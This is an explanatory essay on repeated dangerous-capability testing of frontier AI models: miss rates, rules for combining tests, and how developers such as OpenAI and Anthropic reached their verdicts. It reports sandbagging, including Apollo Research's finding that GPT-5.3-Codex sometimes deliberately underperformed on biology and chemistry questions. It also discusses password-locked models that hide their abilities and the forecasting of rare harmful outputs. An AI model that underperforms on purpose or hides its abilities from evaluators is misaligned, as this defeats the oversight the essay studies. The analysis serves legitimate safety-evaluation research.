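# Repeated Testing for Dangerous AI Capabilities: What Each Round Misses and What Emerges Between Rounds

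## What is tested, and two ways a dangerous capability goes unnoticed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network on its own. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A model learns its abilities from a very large body of data instead of having them programmed by hand, so its developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

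If the tests reveal a dangerous capability, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. If they reveal none, the developer usually goes ahead with the model. The negative results therefore matter a great deal, as does how soon somebody checks them again. A round is one complete set of tests, run on a model at one time and ending in a verdict.

### What the tests look for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early list of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception, persuasion, political strategy, and a model's ability to build other AI systems or copy itself onto outside computers. The focus in practice has been narrower. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper named biological, chemical and cyber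 risk as the main concerns of the companies and the American and British institutes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds automated AI research to those. It places autonomous action one tier lower, among the capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet formally track. Examples include carrying out a long attack without human direction, or surviving and replicating while resisting shutdown. One condition for formal tracking is that somebody can build a test whose results closely follow the potential for harm. That is sensible, but it means a capability can stay outside the main tests because nobody knows how to measure it.

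Nobody can test the harmful act itself, so testers use a stand-in. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four steps: evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that estimate its ability to do so, try to get the model to perform those tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. A criterion is a test together with the score that counts as a positive result.

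A proxy test can be far removed from the harm it stands for. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), human experts scored 22 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, while gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, scored about 41 per cent. But growing a virus takes more than knowledge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, reports that non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. Carter Musheno, who wrote the guide, concludes that a test should measure how much closer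 a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given what that actor already has.

### What a threshold sets in motion

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, among other things, it can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires tighter security and protections against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. A model reaches Critical if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI has committed in writing to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

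Successive models can fall on different sides of a capability threshold. OpenAI rated the cyber capability of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising the framework.

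Anthropic commits to less at its capability thresholds than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the thresholds, including one for models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. For each threshold, the policy lists the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

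### Capability and inclination

A capability test doesn't measure whether a model would do the harmful thing unasked. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model is able to do from its propensity, or inclination, to do it, and they use a different kind of evaluation for each. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous, because its user may intend harm.

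*PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' general ability, as ranked on the comparison site LMArena, was largely unrelated to their propensity for unsafe conduct, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

The separation between ability and inclination breaks down if a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, because its unwillingness then looks like inability. OpenAI plans to find test methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues treat sandbagging as an open research problem and call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

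### Why one round is not enough

Even an honest model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, further training and computing power that testers use to draw out its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of a common class of memory flaws. Another team then gave the model better scaffolding, which is software that surrounds a model and organises its work, without retraining it. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

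So a verdict can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, and usually the model does change. Developers fine-tune it after release (train it a little further on selected data) and connect it to new tools. They also train successors at a quickening pace. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less additional training than before, so it released them more often and testing had to keep up.

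The proposal to test at intervals goes back to Shevlane and colleagues. They suggested that before a large training run, a developer should test weaker models and try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. During the run, researchers could repeat the evaluations "at regular intervals". In practice this means testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Testing should continue after release, because users find new uses and new ways of prompting, and because the developer may update the model. Shevlane and colleagues did not specify how long the intervals should be. Companies and legislators have since written various triggers for a new round of testing into policy and law.

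### One model, two rounds

Suppose a company tests a hypothetical model called Heron in March by asking it to break into 30 practice servers. The testers count ten or more successes as a positive result. Heron breaks into two, and the company releases it. In a second round in September, Heron breaks into 19.

In one history that fits those scores, testers in March gave Heron a single attempt at each server and no way to run the code it wrote. In September they let it run its code, read the error messages and try again. The company had not changed the model in between, and Heron would have broken into about 19 servers in March if the testers had used the September method. This is a test miss, which means that the capability was present during a round but the testers did not find it.

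In another case, the testers used the generous method both times, and their March verdict was correct at the time because Heron could not yet break into servers. In May the company trained Heron further on programming problems, and it also gained that skill. This is interval emergence, in which a capability is absent during one round and appears before the next.

The scores are two and 19 in both histories, so the company can't tell from the scores alone which one happened. If the company kept the March checkpoint, it can find out more by running the September test on that version. If the old version now breaks into 19 servers, March was a test miss. If it still breaks into two, interval emergence becomes the better explanation, though not a certain one, because a weaker version might need still more help to show the same skill.

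Some cases are borderline. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better if prompted to reason step by step. It seems more useful to say that GPT-3 had this ability all along and to call an earlier negative result a test miss, since anyone who discovered the technique sooner could have used it sooner. Fine-tuning makes it harder to distinguish missed abilities from new ones, because a little extra training may bring out a skill the model already had, while a lot may create a new one.

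### Why the remedies differ

How good was the March test? Imagine that the testers had 50 models that they knew could break into such servers, and that the March test came out positive for 40 of them. Its sensitivity, the probability of a positive result when the capability is present, would be 80 per cent. Its miss rate, the probability of a negative result when the capability is present, would be the remaining 20 per cent. (Real testers have no such collection of known cases, which makes the figures hard to come by.)

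A test miss calls for a more sensitive test. Repeating the old test helps only if the miss was due to chance. If each round independently had a 20 per cent chance of missing the capability, two rounds in a row would both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But Heron failed in the first history because it had no way to run its code, and the same would have been true in April and May. A company that responded to the September surprise by testing every month with the March method would have been falsely reassured six times as often. A test miss that recurs because its cause stays in place is called a persistent miss.

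In the second history, a better test in March would not have helped, because the model did not yet have the capability. The model gained it in May and the company found out in September. During this detection lag of four months, the public was using a model more dangerous than its last verdict indicated. Monthly rounds would have cut the lag to about a month at most, and a round right after the May training, before the updated version was released, would have cut it to almost nothing. The company could also have set an alert threshold below the real one, at, say, five servers, so that it would notice a partial ability before the full one developed. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

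These remedies draw on the same staff and computing budget, so doing more of one leaves less for the other. Drawing out a model's best performance takes time and skilled people, while the tests a company can run frequently tend to be automated and less thorough. OpenAI tries to do both by running scalable evaluations for its frequent releases and checking those evaluations with periodic deeper studies. Whether this works depends on how much the quick tests miss between the deeper studies.

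### What a negative result takes for granted

Developers use negative results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises that these arguments often rely on. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot use it to cause harm. The second is that evaluators will see precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones develop. A precursor is an easier skill on the way to the dangerous one, such as breaking into a server when given hints.

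The first premise fails whenever a test misses a capability that the model has, so how far it holds depends on the miss rate. Suppose the company thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Heron had the capability, and that its test never gave false alarms. A negative result would lower that chance to about 8 per cent if the miss rate were 20 per cent, but only to about 20 per cent if the miss rate were 60 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed attempt to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers drew out a model's best performance. In the example, this means that nobody knows which miss rate applies.

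They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. A company can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the means to fine-tune it. If the testers still fail, most attackers probably would too. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The advantage also does not apply to a model acting for its own ends, which might use its abilities better than any tester could.

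The second premise lets a developer rely on a verdict for the months after it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that it holds only if the precursors appear before the dangerous capability, the gap between them is long enough, and testing is frequent enough for a round to fall within that gap. They see no current way to predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. If the gap is shorter than expected, the precursors and the dangerous capability can both appear between two rounds, in which case more frequent testing would have helped. The precursors and the dangerous capability might also appear at the same time, perhaps because both depend on some third skill. Researchers disagree about how often capabilities appear that suddenly. When they do, frequent testing detects them sooner but cannot give advance warning.

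## How several tests are combined into one verdict

The company in the last example gave Heron one test with one pass mark. A real round contains many tests, and their results rarely agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report released with the model, lists ten biology evaluations, dozens of hacking challenges and a set of AI research tasks. A developer needs a rule, written or unwritten, for turning all those scores into a single yes or no, and different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same scores.

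### Any positive, or all positive

Suppose the company now gives Heron three tests: breaking into practice servers, finding flaws in source code, and moving through a simulated office network. Each test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, so it comes out positive for 10 per cent of models that lack the capability.

Under an any-positive rule, one positive result is enough for a positive verdict. The round misses a capable model only if all three tests miss it. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss on one test makes a miss on another no more likely, the three miss rates multiply: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. In general, with sensitivities s₁, s₂ and s₃ and false alarm rates f₁, f₂ and f₃:

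- sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)
- false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)

The company would miss only 2.7 per cent of capable models, but it would also wrongly flag 27.1 per cent of harmless ones.

Under an all-positive rule, the verdict is positive only if every test is. Now the sensitivities themselves multiply, and so do the false alarm rates:

- sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ × s₃
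- false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × f₃

The false alarm rate falls to one in a thousand, but sensitivity drops to 0.343. The company would miss 65.7 per cent of capable models, more than twice as many as with any one of the tests alone.

Whether a cautious developer should let any single positive result decide the verdict depends on what the tests measure. If they are three ways of looking for the same ability, one clear success shows that the model has it. But if they measure separate skills and an attacker needs all of them, a model that can only find flaws is not yet dangerous in the relevant way, and a negative result on one skill is a real reason for reassurance. However, a noisy test of a necessary skill still misses capable models, and when the verdict requires a positive result on every test, one miss makes the whole verdict negative.

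### When one cause defeats every test

The 2.7 per cent figure is correct only if the misses are independent, which is unlikely when the same team runs the tests on the same model with the same software. Being unable to run its code, for example, would have lowered Heron's scores on all three tests.

Let some shared cause of this kind defeat all three tests in 15 per cent of capable models. Each test keeps its overall sensitivity of 0.7, so on the other 85 per cent of capable models it must do a little better than before: 0.7 / 0.85, or about 0.82. The any-positive rule then misses the whole 15 per cent, plus the few remaining models that all three tests miss by chance:

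0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.82)³ ≈ 0.155

The miss rate is 15.5 per cent, nearly six times what the company would have calculated from the same three sensitivities. A fourth test with the same weakness would lower it only to about 15.1 per cent, and adding more such tests would never bring it below 15 per cent.

| Verdict is positive if | Misses, independent | Misses, shared cause | False alarms, independent |
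|---|---|---|---|
| the only test is positive | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| any of three is positive | 2.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| at least two of three are | 21.6% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| all three are positive | 65.7% | 52.5% | 0.1% |

The all-positive rule does better when the misses share a cause, because they are then concentrated in the same models instead of spread over many. A majority rule performs almost the same either way.

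False alarms can also have a shared cause. For example, a model may have seen the answers to several tests in its training data. If that happened in 5 per cent of harmless models, and each test kept its false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the all-positive rule would raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of cases instead of 0.1 per cent. The any-positive rule's false alarm rate would fall from 27.1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

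The system cards describe several reasons why different tests might all miss the same capability. One is that a model with safety training may refuse to answer a biology question that it could answer well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30 per cent of the questions on one biology test. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, while Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, from which it has removed the safety training.

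Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes did this on questions about biology or chemistry. Software is another shared source of error. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure they were testing it with. They didn't think this posed a significant risk with that model, but a fault introduced this way, whether by accident or not, could affect many tests at once.

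### What mammography adds

Combining tests is a familiar problem in medical statistics. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when a radiologist and an AI program read the same mammograms and make correlated errors. It uses "rule-in" for the any-positive rule, where a positive from either reader makes the verdict positive, and "rule-out" for the all-positive rule, where a negative from either reader clears the patient.

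With two tests, the any-positive rule has a sensitivity of

s₁ + s₂ − (the probability that both are positive when the capability is present)

and the all-positive rule has a sensitivity equal to the term in brackets. The same holds for false alarms, with the probabilities taken over harmless models. These identities need no assumption of independence. The more often two tests succeed on the same capable models, the larger the overlap, which helps the all-positive rule and hurts the any-positive one.

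Mastrianni and colleagues prove a stronger version for several standard statistical models of correlation. They measure performance by the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms. Under the any-positive rule, this area grows as the two tests become less correlated on diseased cases and more correlated on healthy ones. Under the all-positive rule, the reverse is true. A developer who wants any positive to count should therefore look for tests that miss different capable models, since a near-copy of an existing test adds little.

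Their data include 119 cancerous and 271 healthy images from Emory University. Radiologists flagged 76.3 per cent of the cancerous images, and an AI program at one setting flagged 85 per cent. Both flagged the same 69.7 per cent, compared with the 64.9 per cent expected if they had been independent. By the formula above, an any-positive rule would have missed 8.4 per cent of the cancerous images, compared with 3.6 per cent under independence. Correlation therefore more than doubled the misses, even though one reader was a person and the other a program.

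The correlation between the two readers' scores was 0.40 on cancerous images and 0.09 on healthy ones. In the Heron example, the shared cause produces a correlation of about 0.41 between the results of any two tests on capable models. The comparison is loose because one figure is for graded scores and the other is for yes-or-no results, but it suggests that the example is plausible. The results of two AI tests run by one team with one set of tools might easily be more alike than those of a radiologist and a program. AI testers can't check this directly without a collection of known cases.

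### A cheap test first

Expert trials are slow and expensive, so developers often use a cheaper test to decide which models go on to one. If the cheaper test flags 90% of capable models and the expert trial catches 80% of those, the combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If ten of 100 models have the capability, the cheap test sends nine of them on to the expensive test, which then finds about seven. If the false alarm rates are 0.3 and 0.1, the cheap test also sends on 27 of the 90 harmless models, and the expensive test wrongly flags about three of those. The developer runs 36 expensive tests instead of 100 and cuts the false alarm rate to 3 per cent. But the capable model that the cheap test misses never reaches the expensive test, so the combined sensitivity cannot exceed 0.9, however good the expensive test becomes.

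A two-stage rule is a less expensive form of the all-positive rule, since a model has to be positive on both tests to get a positive verdict. It saves money by giving the second test only to models that were positive on the first. A team that has just completed a thorough expert study of those models can easily forget about the ones the first test screened out.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a three-stage sequence. Developers first compare a new model with older ones on standard benchmarks. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for the specific skills that experts consider bottlenecks to serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of the threat, for example by measuring how far novices get with and without the model. The Forum adds that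 developers often run the stages in parallel or go back and forth between them.

Anthropic has relied on the comparison stage for some of its less powerful models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model.

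This is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake in the older verdict carries over to the new one. If a round missed a capability in Mythos 5, finding that Sonnet 5 is weaker is weak evidence that Sonnet 5 lacks it. A generally weaker model can also be stronger in one dangerous speciality. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this possibility and suggests that domain experts watch for it.

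### Easier tests and alert thresholds

A developer can avoid most of the sensitivity lost at the cheap stage by making the cheap test a strictly easier version of the expensive one, such as the same servers with hints. Any model that would pass the full test would also pass the easy one, so the easy test would not screen out any model that the full test would have caught. In the example, the combined sensitivity would be 0.8 instead of 0.72. The easy test also gives more information about weak models, which would all score near zero on the full version.

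This only works if the cheap test is strictly easier than the full one. If the two are merely related, some models will do well on the full test and badly on the cheap one, and the developer has to lower the pass mark on the cheap test to allow for that. How far to lower it depends on how well scores on one test predict scores on the other. The developer also has to be ready to run the full test as soon as the cheap one comes out positive, or else to wait, because an early warning is of little use if the full test takes another six months to build.

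An alert threshold is a criterion with a lower pass mark, and it works in a similar way. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can break into 40 per cent of servers like Heron's. It would break into 12 of the 30 on average, but by chance it would fall short of the usual mark of ten about 18 per cent of the time. It would fall short of an alert threshold of five less than 1 per cent of the time.

The lower threshold again produces more false alarms. A model that can break into only 15 per cent of such servers would reach ten successes about once in a hundred rounds, but it would reach five almost half the time. These figures assume that each server is an independent trial with the same chance of success. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alert only leads to a closer look, but much less so if it delays a release by months. An alert threshold also gives little protection against a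 single problem that affects every trial. Heron broke into two servers when it had no way to run its code, so it would have stayed below both thresholds. The right size for the safety buffer depends on how fast models improve between rounds.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: treated as High

OpenAI's February 2026 verdict on the cyber capability of GPT-5.3-Codex came closer to following an explicit rule than most. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to break into systems, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It tested the ability to find and exploit flaws with professional capture-the-flag contests, in which the model has to retrieve hidden text by hacking. It tested start-to-finish attacks with Cyber Range, a set of emulated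 networks, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark that uses real flaws in web applications.

OpenAI's rule was all-positive. It describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, and its testers call the pass marks "canary thresholds", so they are alert thresholds in the sense above. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High while expecting capability to keep rising quickly, and had called GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but still not High.

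GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but that it could not rule this out and would treat the model as High as a precaution. In Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman described it more simply as OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The difference matters for later counts of models that have crossed a threshold, because OpenAI gave this model a positive verdict without confirming that it had reached High.

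OpenAI requires a positive on every test, which makes misses more likely, but it also sets low thresholds and treats doubtful cases as High, which makes them less likely. The net effect depends on where the thresholds lie. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High because it was not consistent enough. Yet on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, it scored 87 per cent, against 90 per cent for its successor. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The two models' capture-the-flag results were level. The large difference was on Cyber Range, where the older model solved 53 per cent of scenarios and its successor solved 80 per cent. If consistency on CVE-Bench kept the older model below High, a few lucky runs could have changed its verdict.

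The choice of tests also affected the verdict. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, also gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, and it solved none of them. If OpenAI had included those scenarios in its rule, which required a positive result on every test, the verdict would have been negative.

False alarms have a downside here too, because OpenAI's safeguards for this model require people who often use its riskier cyber functions to verify their identity to keep full access. Many of these people defend computer systems for a living, but OpenAI judged the safeguards worth the inconvenience.

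### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey decides

Anthropic sorts its tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations, but uses these terms differently from the mammography researchers. A low score on a rule-out evaluation is supposed to show that the model is below a capability threshold, while a high score shows only that this evaluation can no longer rule the capability out. Rule-in evaluations have higher bars and are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Even a positive rule-in result does not settle the verdict, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide after considering all the evidence, including an internal team's critique of the testers' report.

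Within a single test, Anthropic's approach is close to an any-positive rule. It tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, and for its automated biology tests it reported the highest score from any snapshot. It has no formula for combining the results of different tests.

The hardest decision was whether Opus 4.6 had crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 passed most of the marks on the automated tests. It scored 0.612 on one suite of research tasks, just over the rule-out mark of 0.6. With experimental scaffolding, it sped up computer code 427-fold on another task, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. But on a task that required writing a compiler, it passed only 66 per cent of the complex checks, short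 of the 90 per cent mark. The model would therefore have crossed the threshold under a rule that requires only one positive result, but not under a rule that requires every result to be positive.

Anthropic used neither. It regarded most of the tests as saturated, meaning the model scored too high for them to be informative, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent, and reported that all had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. The final count was zero out of 16. Anthropic had not set a pass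 mark for the survey in advance.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It found that one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short, so the accurate count was 15 out of 15 direct answers. It also pointed out that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered estimates as different as 1 per cent and 45 per cent. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged low answers.

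In its follow-up, Anthropic questioned only the five of the 16 people whose answers pointed to danger. This is a two-stage rule that rechecks positive answers and accepts negative ones, so it reduces false alarms but can add misses and cannot remove any. If Anthropic had questioned all 16, some of the other eleven might have changed their answers toward danger. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them.

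METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on evidence that Anthropic hadn't presented, including METR's own measurements of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of research. So the verdict was probably right, but the survey alone did not establish it.

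### What was fixed in advance, and what was not

Anthropic had fixed some of its biology criteria beforehand. In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology worked on novel biological procedures, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some complete successes, which amounts to an all-positive rule within a single test. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but experts judged no plan likely to succeed, so the trial did not meet the criterion.

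In another trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and assessors counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. Fewer errors indicate a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8, explaining that experts thought this better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into laboratory work. The lower threshold makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. For example, a later model that averaged three errors would no longer trigger the criterion. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 errors.

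The threshold definitions can also change. Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to raise the threshold.

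By July 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same verdicts on Claude Mythos 5 in June, but admitted that the CB-2 verdict was much less clear than for earlier models and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 the company's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

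Developers have good reasons to use judgement when combining tests. Tests go out of date faster than developers can replace them, and a mechanical rule would have kept applying marks that no longer meant much. Under an any-positive rule, Opus 4.6 would have counted as able to replace a researcher because it was very good at speeding up code. By METR's account, that would have been a false alarm. People can also notice things no test was designed to measure, such as the poor taste and weak grasp of context that Anthropic's staff described.

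One objection to combining test results by judgment is that the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model, and they decide after seeing the scores. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards but that its system for choosing had broken down. If a model passes nearly every test for a capability, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that the tests were too easy and re-examine earlier negative results as well. The most serious objection for anyone relying on repeated rounds, it seems to me, is that nobody can estimate how often an unwritten rule would miss a dangerous capability.

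## How miss rates are estimated when the truth is unknown

Even a written rule is only as reliable as the miss rates it uses, and those are hard to estimate because nobody has a collection of models known to have dangerous capabilities. Medicine has collections of confirmed cases because a biopsy can detect a cancer that a radiologist overlooked. AI testers have no equivalent way to confirm what a test missed. They learn that a model can break into servers by watching it do so, which means someone's test has already caught any model they could add to a collection.

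The list therefore leaves out the models that every test has missed so far, and a miss rate measured on it comes out too low. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it does a task well when prompted, and possesses it if it would do the task well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the skill. One good prompt is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but to show that it doesn't, testers would have to rule out every prompt they haven't tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 document, concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

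Even a perfect list would have to be long, because with only 50 models, as in the earlier example, a measured miss rate of 20 per cent could plausibly reflect a true rate from about 10 to 34 per cent. Researchers can, however, estimate parts of the miss rate, one cause at a time.

### Twenty failures in a row

Chance is the easiest cause to deal with. Suppose the testers let Heron attack the same server 20 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate per run is p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. A success rate of 14 per cent would produce such a streak only about 5 per cent of the time, so the testers can say, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the true rate is below about 14 per cent. For n failures in a row:

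- upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

The testers need about 300 failed runs to bring the bound down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

The more tries an attacker gets, the lower the bound has to be. A model that succeeds in 3 per cent of runs has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Yet a round of 20 test runs would miss 54 per cent of such models, even if it counted a single success as a positive result.

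Many tries help an attacker only if the attacker has the resources to make them and can tell which one worked. Both conditions usually hold for breaking into a server, but they hold less well for a laboratory protocol, where checking a single attempt may take weeks. The success rate of a single run therefore matters more for laboratory protocols.

The bound also applies only to the conditions the testers ran. Twenty runs against one server provide little evidence about other servers. If the testers in March had run Heron 3,000 times without letting it execute its code, they would have got a very low bound that was correct for that set-up but much too low for the one they used in September.

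### Forecasting the best prompt out of 100,000

Once a model is public, people ask it for the same thing in thousands of ways, and some prompts work much better than others. A developer can't try them all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for testing a limited set of prompts and using the results to estimate how well the best prompt in a much larger set would work.

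They generated many prompts, each asking how to make one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer contains the harmful content. This gives more information than a yes or no, because two prompts that fail every time a tester tries them may still have different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 10,000 and one in a million.

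They then looked only at the ten highest values in the sample and extended the trend. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. By a result from the statistics of extreme values, the logarithm of Q(n) should shrink towards zero as a power of n, which gives a straight line:

- log(−log Q(n)) = a − b × log n

Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. These rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent to three quarters of its size. If every further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and −1.69 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then work about once in 50 tries, although a tester who had tried each of the first 1,000 a few times would probably have seen no successes.

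When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they give a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the most successful ones.

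The method works only if future users write the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but real attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while popular models answer billions of requests a day. The models in the experiment had safety training, and much of the rarity came from their refusing to answer. The forecasts therefore largely predict how often that training fails, which limits their use for capability testing. The method could in principle also forecast rare successes at a hard task, but not what a model will do with a tool that the testers never gave it.

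### Models built with something to find

Another way to estimate miss rates when a model's true abilities are unknown is to train models with known, hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show their full ability on certain tasks only when the prompt contained a password, and to do poorly otherwise. Anyone with the password can confirm that the ability is there. A second group then tries to draw it out without the password, and comparing its score with the password score shows how well its elicitation works.

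Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding the model for correct answers. This often worked, but it could fail completely if the model's first attempts were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward.

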